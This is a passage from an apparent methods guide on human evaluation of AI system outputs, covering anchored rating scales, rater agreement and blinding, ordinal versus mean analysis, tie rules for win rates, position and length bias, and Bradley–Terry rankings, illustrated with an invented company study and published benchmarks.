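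To measure agreement between these experts, the researchers scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between two experts' scores from 1. The experts' agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% expected from two raters who each tossed a coin between win and loss. A single expert's verdict on one output is therefore quite noisy, and the headline figure of 47.6% is credible mainly because it averages so many verdicts.

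That figure had risen to roughly 74% by the 2026 conference poster. Some later work on the tasks, including the energy study by Zeinali and colleagues, uses model judges, so its win rates are not directly comparable with the experts' verdicts.

Raters for the Remote Labor Index look at the brief, the input files and the freelancer's work, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. They choose one of three verdicts on the AI's work: worse than the freelancer's and unacceptable, as good and acceptable, or better and acceptable. Both acceptable verdicts count as successes, and the majority of three raters decides. The researchers had tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than in GDPval, perhaps because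 a missing file or an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one is easy to spot.

By November 2026, the best score on the index had reached 41.3%, according to the results table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

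Some of the rise since 2025 may not come from better models. By the time the best score was 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety had changed how it ran the agents. Each agent now had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. These changes are sensible for finding out what current AI can do, but to measure how much the models themselves had improved, the researchers would need to rerun an old model with the new tools.

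The same update shows why the index still uses human raters. The researchers built an automated judge and calibrated it so that the average success rate it gave four earlier systems matched the human raters' average. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while the human raters gave it 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be adequate for tracking relative progress, but it would have badly misled a company that relied on it for a release decision.

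### Hiding which system wrote what

Raters who know which output comes from the new system may favour it or look harder for faults in it. Blinding hides each output's source from raters. A team removes system names from labels, file names and metadata, and randomises which output comes first.

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names, but said that experts might still have recognised the models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They left these clues in because removing them would have meant changing the outputs. In the Remote Labor Index, raters know which work is human because they use it as the reference for judging the AI's.

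Converting every output to plain text would hide some of the clues, but it would also remove headings, tables and layout that users care about. Raters generally need the output in the form the user would receive, with every file. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A rater who saw only the picture would have missed this.

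Blinding is rarely perfect, so it is worth checking how well it worked. After raters have finished judging, the team can show them some pairs and ask which output came from the new system. Out of 100 independent guesses, between 40 and 60 will usually be right by chance, so 75 would show that raters could recognise the source. It would not prove that recognising the source biased their judgements. A rater may guess that the better output came from the new system because it was better, so a high win rate among people who guessed correctly is weak evidence of favouritism. Asking a separate group to guess, without judging quality, gives a cleaner measure of how recognisable the systems are.

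### The set-up of the invented study

The company draws its 400 prompts at random from real customer questions. It chooses the number of prompts based on how small a difference it wants to detect. It removes personal details and excludes all questions from customers whose questions were used in training or tuning. The sample should roughly match the real mix of questions, so the overall result needs no weighting, but it will include few requests of any rare type, so the study will show little about them.

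Each system produces one output per prompt with the settings that customers will get, and the first output counts even if it is a refusal or an error message. For each prompt, three raters see the outputs in their original format, without system names and in random order. At the end, the company asks the raters to guess which system produced a few of the outputs.

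## Writing a five-point quality scale

The company has 400 prompts with two outputs each, and now needs a scale for rating the outputs. No standard scale exists. In the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, the most common criterion was fluency, which only 13 papers used, and 25 other criteria appeared in one paper each. Fourteen papers used five-point ratings, six used two points, five used three, and a few used four, seven or ten. A 4 in one of these studies meant little in another. Even within a single study, a 4 may not mean much unless the raters agree on what it stands for.

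### From one quality to five anchors

The company starts by choosing one quality, helpfulness, and defines it as how useful the output is to the user for the task in the prompt. A definition such as "accurate, clear and friendly" would leave each rater to decide how to score a friendly reply with a mistake in it.

Next, the company decides what a user could do with an output at each level. It starts with the line between 3 and 4, which matters most for release because a user can send a 4 without correcting it. Each anchor has one clear example and one that a reasonable rater might score a point higher or lower, along with a ruling on its score. The examples below all answer the earlier parcel prompt, but a real guide would use several kinds of prompt.

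| Rating | What the user could do with the output | Clear example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Use it as it is, with nothing worth changing | "I'm afraid we close at 5 p.m. on Friday, so 6 will be too late. Could you come earlier that day?" | The same reply with "Hello" in front. A 5 rather than a 4, since most users would leave the greeting in. |
| 4 | Use it as it is, but probably polish the wording | "We close at 5 p.m. on Friday. Come before then." | A correct, polite reply in three sentences instead of two. A 4 rather than a 3, since the user could still send it. |
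| 3 | Use it after one correction | "We close at 5 p.m. on Friday, but you are welcome to come on Saturday morning." Saturday isn't in the prompt. | "Sorry, 6 p.m. on Friday is too late. Could you come earlier?" A 3 rather than a 4, since the user has to add the closing time. |
| 2 | Keep part of it, but rewrite most of it | Four paragraphs of invented collection rules, with the right closing time in the third | "We close at 4 p.m. on Friday, but we can deliver on Saturday for free." A 2 rather than a 3, since the time and the offer both need correcting. |
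| 1 | Keep none of it | A refusal to write the reply | "Yes, 6 p.m. on Friday is fine. See you then!" A 1 rather than a 2, since the whole message is wrong, however friendly. |

If the scale had only the labels "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" and "very good", one rater could call the Saturday reply good because it is polite and answers the question. Another could call it poor because it may send a customer to a locked shop. Both would be using the scale correctly, so they would have no way to settle the disagreement. With the anchors, they only have to agree on how many corrections the reply needs.

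Some evidence suggests that raters agree more about things they can observe. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. On the same batches of recordings, one reviewer scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than another. Reviewers had to judge for themselves how long a pause was too long, but they hardly differed on whether the video had frozen. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, also report that agreement rose when researchers repeated an earlier rating study with clearer definitions, guidance and training.

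Anchors based on editing work poorly for serious errors that are quick to fix. A wrong dose in a medical answer takes seconds to correct, so the answer could get a 3 even though a user who missed the mistake might come to harm. The company uses error flags for such cases, which keeps the scale simple.

A few raters then pilot the scale by scoring the same outputs independently. The protocol in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, has two raters score 10 shared responses and discuss every gap of two points or more. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five sessions and then met with a moderator to settle unclear wording. The team didn't change the anchors and noted the agreed interpretations only informally, so later raters would have had to learn them some other way. It is safer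 to write each agreed interpretation into the anchor or its borderline example.

One-point gaps can also reveal a bad anchor. Suppose three raters score 20 pilot outputs, which gives 60 pairs of ratings. If 14 pairs have one 3 and one 4, and only six have two 3s or two 4s, the company should rewrite the descriptions that separate those two points. Some disagreement in the middle of the scale is normal, though. In *SHOE* (2026), raters scored the similarity of interactions between people and objects from 0 to 4. They mostly agreed on items whose most common score was 0 or 4, and disagreed more on those in between. This is partly because a rater who is unsure about a 0 or a 4 can only miss in one direction.

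### Contrastive ESA

Translation researchers have tested anchors much like these. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) revises Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a translator marks the errors in one translation and then scores it from 0 to 100. The old guidelines labelled four points on the scale, such as "flawed" at 33 and "good" at 66. The new ones describe five bands, mainly by how much editing a translation needs: little or no proofreading at 85–100, light proofreading at 65–80, substantial revision at 45–60, a major rewrite at 25–40, and complete retranslation at 0–20. Translators complete a tutorial first and score in steps of 5. They can see several translations of the same text side by side, which is why the method is called contrastive.

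The team tested the guidelines and the side-by-side display in separate trials. Professional translators judged Japanese translations of 97 English passages, and the team showed them some translations twice to check whether they gave the same scores again. The smaller trial covered four sources of translations and the larger one covered ten, and both included a human translator.

| Trial and method | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two translators' scores | Average gap between one translator's two scores |
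|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller trial, old guidelines, one translation at a time | 151 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| Smaller trial, new guidelines, one at a time | 167 | 13.4 | 5.5 |
| Larger trial, new guidelines, one at a time | 78 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| Larger trial, two together | 55 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| Larger trial, three together | 54 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| Larger trial, four together | 59 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The new guidelines brought translators' scores closer together but made the work about 11% slower. Translators also marked more errors, 3.5 per passage instead of 2.8, so they may have been reading more closely. The anchors may not be the only reason the scores were closer, because the tutorial, the coarser scale and a colour-coded display were introduced at the same time. The ranking of the four sources did not become more stable. When the team recomputed it from parts of the data, it matched the full ranking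 about equally well under both sets of guidelines (0.962 for the new and 0.964 for the old, where 1 is a perfect match).

The time saving came from showing translations together. With three on the screen, translators spent 31% less time per passage and disagreed with each other less, though they were no better at repeating their own scores. A fourth translation made them slower again. Different translators worked on the two trials, so times can't be compared between them.

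Showing outputs together can also distort their scores. A system's translations scored about half a point lower, on average, when they appeared beside stronger ones. This drop is small, but it is nearly as large as the 0.6-point gap between the top two systems when translators saw three translations at a time. A translation's position on the screen made little difference. Zouhar and colleagues chose at random which translations appeared together, so no system was always shown beside the strongest ones.

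The invented company can't do this because it has only two systems, so each would always appear beside the other. Its raters therefore score each output on its own, in random order, before they see the pair. This saves less time, but it helps raters judge each output against the anchors.

### Choosing the format

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend a seven-point scale with verbal anchors, because in most of the experiments they reviewed, shorter scales were less reliable and longer ones were no more reliable. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) review the research on human ratings and find it inconclusive on whether more points are better.

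In *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers judged how positive 100 product reviews were, with ten judgements per review in each format. Agreement was 0.74 for both a seven-point scale and a slider, and 0.64 for a blank line that workers clicked on (1 would be perfect). For averages of ten judgements, reliability was 0.96 for the scale and the slider and 0.94 for the line, so the format hardly mattered. Three points are probably too few. In pilots for *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020), experts found the steps on a three-point scale too large, and the team moved to five points without losing agreement.

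The company chooses five points mainly because it can describe five different things a user might do with an output. It would struggle to write seven anchors that raters could tell apart, and points without anchors would have the same problem as bare labels. The scale in *Contrastive ESA* has this problem to some extent, since it has 21 possible scores and only five descriptions.

Some researchers leave out the middle point so that raters have to lean one way, as on the six-point scales in most of Howcroft and Rieser's data. This makes sense if the middle means "neither good nor bad", which is an easy choice for a tired rater. On the company's scale, a 3 means the user has something to correct, so there is less reason to remove it. The numbers on a scale also affect ratings. In an experiment that Jo and colleagues describe, people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from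 −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. A team that renumbers its scale between rounds may therefore see its ratings change for reasons unrelated to the systems.

Choosing between one overall score and several separate ones is harder. Van der Lee and colleagues advise rating qualities separately, which gives a better idea of what to fix. An overall impression can also miss real changes. In the job-interview study, a combined score for nine technical qualities rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month, after adjusting for reviewer, while reviewers' overall impressions showed no clear trend. But if the company used separate scores for a release decision, someone would have to decide how to weigh a gain in clarity against a loss in accuracy. With an overall score, raters make that judgment when they have just read the output. The company collects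 only overall helpfulness ratings and uses error flags to look for causes.

*How to do human evaluation* (Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2023) explains that psychologists often measure one quality with several questions, which lets them check whether the answers are consistent. This works well for a questionnaire about trust that each participant fills in once, but it would multiply the work for a rater who has hundreds of outputs to score.

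Raters also need a "cannot judge" option for outputs outside their knowledge, since otherwise they are likely to guess. The argument-quality team added one to its scale, and *When Empathy Misses the Goal* allows "N/A" on one of its three scales. The company should count these answers separately for each system. If raters cannot judge 8% of the candidate's outputs but only 2% of the baseline's, the remaining ratings no longer cover the same prompts. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* also requires a written reason for the highest and lowest scores. This probably prevents some careless extreme scores, but it also gives raters a reason to choose middle scores, which don't require an explanation.

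### Signs that a scale is failing

If nearly every output gets a 4 or a 5, the scale can't show much difference between systems. Reviewers in the job-interview study gave full marks on a typical quality in more than 90% of recordings, so any change in the combined score came from a few qualities. Model judges have a similar problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 model judges rate pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. On a 1–5 scale, one of the best judges gave the preferred response a higher score in 50% of pairs and at least an equal score in 93%, so more than 40% of pairs were ties. Human ratings don't always bunch like this. In two sets the paper summarises, they averaged 3.8 and 3.5, with standard deviations above 1. When they do bunch, the company can use harder prompts or move the top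 anchors further apart.

Raters may also use different parts of the scale. In the job-interview study, one reviewer's combined scores were 0.79 standard deviations below the other's. Because the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the average score looked flat from March to August even though the agent was improving. A single correction for strictness would not have worked, because that reviewer was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings against the other's 5.0%. The company can look for such differences by comparing how often each rater gives each score, preferably on shared outputs. It also has every rater score both outputs for a prompt, so that a strict rater lowers both scores and the difference between them changes little, though this doesn't help with a rater who gives everything a 4.

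Raters' standards can also drift within a single round. Showing raters some outputs twice, without telling them, helps detect this. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowd workers rated 180 words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale, and the ratings they changed moved by an average of 1.27 points.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged, among other things, whether passages were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One annotator labelled two batches on different days and called 5.6% of recent papers' passages annoying in the first and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. Because the passages were in random order, this change affected the overall rate more than it affected comparisons between groups.

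*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests treating repeat ratings on a five-point scale as consistent if they are within one point of each other. This standard is too low on its own, because someone who ignored the outputs and picked ratings at random, in the same proportions as the candidate's ratings below, would meet it 72% of the time. The company should also count exact matches, and compare both figures with chance.

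Finally, a rater's impression of one quality can influence their rating of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. Van der Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which ratings of different qualities correlated when raters gave them together, and correlated less when raters judged each quality separately. Some qualities may actually be related, so a correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect. A better test is to plant factual errors in both fluent and poorly written outputs. If raters lower the accuracy scores only for the poorly written ones, they aren't judging accuracy separately from fluency.

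### Reading the company's ratings

The company uses the median of the three raters' scores for each output, so that every output counts once. These are the invented results.

| System | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean | Share at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 12 | 36 | 92 | 160 | 100 | 3.75 | 65% |
| Baseline | 12 | 48 | 120 | 140 | 80 | 3.57 | 55% |

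The candidate's mean is 0.18 higher. Both systems answered the same prompts, so the company subtracts the baseline's rating from the candidate's for each prompt. These differences have a standard deviation of 1.1, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.18 ± 1.96 × 1.1/√400, or 0.07 to 0.29. If the company had treated the ratings as two separate samples, the interval would have been 0.04 to 0.32.

Ratings are ordered categories, and averaging them assumes that every step is worth the same, which the anchors don't support. For example, moving from 3 to 4 saves the user a correction, while moving from 4 to 5 only saves some polishing.

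Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article they checked that analysed ordered ratings treated them as ordinary numbers. They show that this can hide a real difference, create a false one or, as in the earlier rounding example, reverse the order of two systems. Suppose two systems have the same average quality, 4.5, on a hidden continuous scale, and raters round to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If one system's quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other's has 2, their mean ratings are about 4.48 and 3.97. The less consistent system gets a lower mean because its best outputs can't score above 5. Liddell and Kruschke also show that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem.

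The usual alternative is the ordered-probit model, which assumes that each output has a quality on a hidden scale and that four cut points divide the scale into five ratings. If a system's quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1, then

P(rating = k) = Φ(τₖ − μ) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − μ)

where τₖ is the cut point between ratings k and k + 1, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The lowest rating has no lower cut point and the highest has no upper one. The model estimates the cut points from the data, so the steps need not be equal. Fuller versions include each rater's strictness and each prompt's difficulty. To avoid the false difference in the example above, the model would also have to let the spread vary between systems. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* is a tutorial on fitting such models in the programming language R.

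Howcroft and Rieser argue that the ordinal model is also better for small studies. In their simulations, based on real ratings of generated text, an ordinal model with 50 items detected differences about as often as a model of means with 100. However, they generated the data with an ordinal model, which probably favoured that kind of analysis.

Some papers defend the use of means. *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* points to studies since the 1930s in which standard tests worked well on this kind of data. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* reports only a modest loss of power in simulations, which a sample about 25% larger would make up. The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the example with unequal spreads, the mean ratings do differ, and a standard test would be right to detect that, but it would be a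 mistake to conclude that average hidden quality differs. A company might still reasonably prefer the more consistent system.

In practice, ordinal models and analyses of means often agree. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated how well labels fitted, some written by a language model and some by humans. The language model's labels had a higher mean rating (3.98 against 3.50) and more ratings of 4 or above (79% against 63%), and they came out ahead in both an ordinal model and a model of means. The two analyses also agreed in direction for experts' ratings of simulated counselling in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025). It is sensible to report the mean and run an ordinal model as a check, especially if the study is small, the spreads differ or ratings pile up at one end.

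An even simpler check is to compare the systems at every point on the scale. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend doing this before comparing averages and give a way to test whether the pattern would hold beyond the sample.

| Share of outputs rated | Candidate | Baseline | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or above | 97% | 97% | 0 |
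| 3 or above | 88% | 85% | 3 |
| 4 or above | 65% | 55% | 10 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 |

The four gaps add up to 18 percentage points, which is the difference of 0.18 between the means. If the company thought the step from 3 to 4 was worth twice as much as the others, it would count that step's 10-point gap twice and get a difference of 0.28. The candidate isn't behind at any step, so its average in this sample would be higher however the company valued the steps between 2 and 5. An ordered-probit model fitted to the counts also puts the candidate ahead, by about 0.2 standard deviations on the hidden scale.

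The "4 or above" row is probably the most useful for the release decision, because it shows that users could send 65% of the candidate's replies without correcting them, compared with 55% of the baseline's. The interval for that 10-point gain runs from about 3 to 17 points, even when calculated without using the pairing. In the top row, each system has 12 outputs that a user would have to throw away, so the ratings provide no evidence that the candidate fails completely less often.

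## Comparing outputs with a baseline and computing the win rate

The company's raters first score each output on its own. Each rater then compares the two outputs, because the company also wants to know which one people would choose when they see both.

### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

The rater sees the parcel prompt with two replies under it, labelled "Reply 1" and "Reply 2" in random order. The rater answers the question "If you had written this prompt, which reply would you rather have?" and gives a short reason, such as "Reply 2 offers Saturday, which isn't in the prompt." A narrower question could give a different result. If the company asked which reply was friendlier, the candidate's would probably win, even though it invents a Saturday opening.

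Three raters judge each pair. To get one verdict per prompt, the company orders their answers from loss to tie to win and takes the middle one. If two raters prefer the baseline's reply, the candidate loses even if the third overlooks the Saturday problem. One win, one tie and one loss make a tie. Under this rule, a 2–1 vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Averaging the three answers would distinguish the two, but the middle answer is easier to explain and matches how the company combined its ratings.

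The company calculates its interval from the 400 verdicts, not the 1,200 votes. Three votes on the same pair provide less information about the systems than three votes on different pairs, so treating every vote as independent would make the interval too narrow.

### Which answers to allow

In the simplest format, raters must pick one of the two outputs. They can't avoid a hard decision by calling it a tie, and even a slight preference gets recorded. But a rater who sees no difference has to choose on some other basis, possibly the position or length of the outputs.

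A tie option lets raters record that they have no preference. But some raters use it much more readily than others, and a rater in a hurry can mark every comparison as a tie.

Some studies add a "both bad" option. Ties between two excellent replies and ties between two useless ones affect the win rate equally, but they mean very different things for a release. The company doesn't need this option because its raters have already scored each reply. A study that collects only comparisons probably does, though raters who choose "both bad" don't record which output was less bad.

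A graded preference, from "much better" to "much worse", can show that a system wins narrowly but loses badly. However, raters differ on what counts as "much better", and averaging the grades means deciding how many slight wins make up for one bad loss. It is safer to compute the win rate from wins, ties and losses alone and read the bad losses separately.

Asking raters to explain their preferences slows them down, but it exposes misreadings and gives engineers problems to fix. Raters can't always tell why they preferred an output, so their reasons are better treated as clues than as measurements.

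The company lets raters choose either reply, "no meaningful preference" or "cannot judge".

### Three win rates from the same verdicts

In the invented study, the candidate wins on 190 prompts, ties on 80 and loses on 130. Three common rules give three different win rates for these counts.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Win rate | 95% confidence interval | Value if people preferred neither system |
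|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a win | (190 + 40) / 400 | 57.5% | 53.2% to 61.8% | 50% |
| Drop the ties | 190 / 320 | 59.4% | 54.0% to 64.8% | 50% |
| Count wins or ties | (190 + 80) / 400 | 67.5% | 62.9% to 72.1% | 60%, with this many ties |

To get the first interval, give each prompt a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The mean score is 0.575. The variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean:

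(190 × 1² + 80 × 0.5² + 130 × 0²) / 400 − 0.575² = 0.525 − 0.331 = 0.194

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.441. Dividing it by √400 gives a standard error of 0.022, so the interval within 1.96 standard errors of 57.5% runs from 53.2% to 61.8%. The whole interval is above 50%, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the candidate's lead.

If raters had to pick a winner and settled the 80 ties by tossing a coin, the expected win rate would still be 57.5%, but by the same calculation the standard error would rise to 0.025 and the interval would be about 12% wider.

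If people preferred neither system, wins and losses would be equally common, and the win rate would be 50% whether ties were dropped or counted as half a win. The third rule counts every tie as a win for the candidate. With ties on 20% of prompts, each system would win 40%, and the candidate would win or tie 60%. In general, parity on this measure is 50% plus half the share of ties. The baseline wins or ties 52.5% in the same study, so both systems win or tie more than half the time. GDPval's 47.6% also counts wins or ties, so the best model lost 52.4% of its comparisons.

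The rule for counting ties can change which of two candidates looks better. Suppose that against the same baseline, X wins 40 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20, while Y wins 60, ties 5 and loses 35. Y leads by 62.5% to 60% if ties count as half a win. X leads by 66.7% to 63.2% if ties are left out, and by 80% to 65% if ties count as full wins.

Before it saw any results, the company chose to count each tie as half a win. This method uses every prompt, and a win rate of 50% means parity with the baseline. Dropping ties can exaggerate a small difference. For example, three wins, one loss and 396 ties would give a win rate of 75%. Counting ties as full wins is reasonable when matching the baseline is enough, as when the baseline is expensive human work, but the report should then also give the share of ties.

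### Timeline-Bench: comparing finished videos

Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026), in *TIMELINE-BENCH*, made this kind of comparison for video editing. They gave each of 16 AI agents 56 jobs, such as cutting a one-minute commercial from about four hours of footage. The agents delivered 863 of a possible 896 videos. Professional editors compared each one with a finished human edit of the same material.

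The team paid the 43 editors by the hour, regardless of their answers. Each editor saw Version A and Version B in random order, with one line about the project's audience and purpose. Editors did not see the full brief, because separate tests checked whether the videos followed it. They could answer only after both videos had played to the end at normal speed with sound, and they could not skip ahead on the first viewing. This safeguard is useful for any output that raters might skim.

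Editors answered the question "Considering the complete viewing experience, which version would you choose for this project?" They could choose either version, report no meaningful preference, or mark the pair "cannot assess" and explain why. Three editors judged each pair, and seven of the 2,589 judgements were "cannot assess".

The editors preferred the human edit in 83.5% of the remaining judgements and the agent's in 11.1%, with no preference in 5.5%. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with added editing advice, won or tied 24.4% of the time. Ties made up 8.3 percentage points of that, so counting each tie as half a win would give it a win rate of about 20%.

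Individual judgements were noisy, with an alpha of 0.10. The human edit won so often that two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 71% of the time, and the editors seldom agreed on which cases were the exceptions. Each agent's overall rate was more dependable. The team estimated that two separate sets of judgements, each with three editors per pair, would give agent rates that correlated at 0.84. The intervals allowed for chance in the choice of both tasks and editors, and they were wide. The best agent's interval ran from 17.1% to 31.7%.

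Of 1,101 notes in which editors explained why they preferred the human edit, 95% mentioned something good about it, and only 44% mentioned a problem in the agent's edit. Flagging errors in the agents' videos would therefore have missed many of the reasons editors preferred the human edits.

Of the 43 editors, 31 reported three years of professional experience or less. Gupta and colleagues also had three AI models score the videos, but the models rated the agents' videos too highly. To match the editors' verdicts, the team had to require an agent's video to outscore the human one by 0.21 to 1.54 standard deviations, depending on the type of job.

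### AI and human peer reviews: two kinds of judge

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 124 draft academic papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write constructive comments. They were a strong baseline because 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews. Ten papers had two human reviews, so there were 134 pairs of human and AI reviews.

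In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the editors did not know that an AI model had written one review in each pair, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). This is fairly good evidence that these editors preferred the AI reviews, but ten pairs are too few to estimate precisely how often they would do so across all 134. Even if the AI reviews had won all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate would have extended down to 69%.

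The other judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which compared all 134 pairs in both orders. A review won only if the model picked it both times. The AI review won every pair, and at least 132 in a later check where the model could also read the paper. Pooling the two sets of judgements would give the AI reviews 160 wins out of 164, or 98%, but that figure would mostly reflect one model's judgements.

King and Worthington tested whether length or style explained the AI reviews' advantage. They compared pairs of similar length and had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and the advantage held in both cases. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

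Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports two further criticisms: that an AI model generated the categories for the detailed comparisons, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The source of the categories matters less because the AI judge made its overall choice from the reviews alone. The editors' possible lack of expertise is more serious because someone outside a field can see that a review is clear and thorough without noticing that its main criticism is wrong. The check for incorrect claims partly addresses this problem. The study did not measure whether papers improved after revision, which is the purpose of the reviews.

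### Position, length, formatting and tone

Position bias is the easiest to measure. In Timeline-Bench, editors preferred the agent's video 10.5% of the time when it was Version A and 11.7% when it was Version B. The difference of −1.2 points had an interval from −3.7 to 1.1, so position may have had no effect. Making editors watch both videos may have helped limit the bias. Model judges can be much more sensitive to order. In Anand's experiment, coming first gave an output an advantage of 8.6 points.

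Human raters, unlike a model, would remember a pair if they judged it a second time, so the company balances the order across prompts and raters. Two of the three raters see the candidate first on 200 prompts, and one of the three does on the other 200. The candidate therefore comes first in 600 of the 1,200 judgements. The company also balances the order for each rater.

Suppose that being shown first adds 4 percentage points to a system's win rate and being shown second subtracts 4. A candidate that wins 61.5% of comparisons when shown first and 53.5% when shown second averages 57.5% if each order is used equally often. Always showing it first would inflate the result to 61.5%. Balancing the order doesn't correct for careless votes: if raters chose by position alone in a tenth of judgements, those votes would split evenly, and a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 59%.

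Length is harder to deal with because it is part of the output. The company can start by splitting its results by which reply was longer. These figures are also invented.

| Candidate's reply | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the baseline's | 240 | 132 | 44 | 64 | 64.2% |
| Shorter than the baseline's | 160 | 58 | 36 | 66 | 47.5% |
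| All | 400 | 190 | 80 | 130 | 57.5% |

Weighting the first two rows equally gives a win rate of 55.8%, with an interval from 51.5% to 60.2%. This estimates the candidate's win rate if it wrote the longer reply half the time. Length may therefore account for part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Statistical models can adjust for several features at once. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the public voting site Chatbot Arena, adjusted for answer length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The method predicts each vote from which two systems are being compared and how much their outputs differ in style, then estimates how the systems would compare if the style were equal. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena still publishes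 the adjusted results.

The main objection to adjusting win rates for style is that style is part of quality. Someone may prefer a list of steps because it is easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain a warning that the shorter one left out. In Timeline-Bench, an agent's win-or-tie rate fell by 6.6 points each time its rate of cutting between shots halved relative to the human edit. Adjusting for pace would remove that effect, even though pace is part of a video editor's job. Adjusted rates also describe outputs that nobody will receive unless the company changes the assistant. The unadjusted rate is therefore better for a release decision, and the adjusted rate helps explain it.

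An experiment gives stronger evidence about the effect of length than an adjustment does. The candidate may write more on the kinds of prompt where it is also more accurate, and an adjustment would then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. In an experiment, the company can shorten some of the candidate's replies without removing any facts and have new raters compare them with the baseline's. Any change in the win rate is then much easier to attribute to length. King and Worthington's rewriting test used the same idea.

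Confident tone is hard to count, so measuring its effect also takes an experiment of this sort. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, 35% of preferences flipped, but that figure combines assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites, and the judges were models. To measure the effect on people, the company could write a confident and a cautious version of the same wrong answer and show them to separate groups of raters. If the confident version wins more often, raters are rewarding tone over accuracy.

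### Ranking more than two systems

Ten systems make 45 possible pairs, and a study may have few votes on some of them. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each system a single score, β. The probability that people prefer system i to system j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Suppose raters compare systems A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair and no ties. The scores that make the observed votes most likely are 0.417 for A, 0 for B and −0.417 for C.

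| Comparison | Wins for the first system | Wins the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 60.3 |
| B against C | 60 | 60.3 |
| A against C | 70 | 69.7 |

The model fits well because the odds roughly multiply. If the odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or a 69% win rate.

Researchers often convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With B at 1,000, A would have about 1,072 and C about 928. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared app designs made by eleven AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and scored 1,220, while GPT-6 Astra scored 1,138. With an 82-point lead, Opus would be expected to beat Astra about 62% of the time. Its overall win rate was higher because it also faced much weaker opponents, such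 as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 701.

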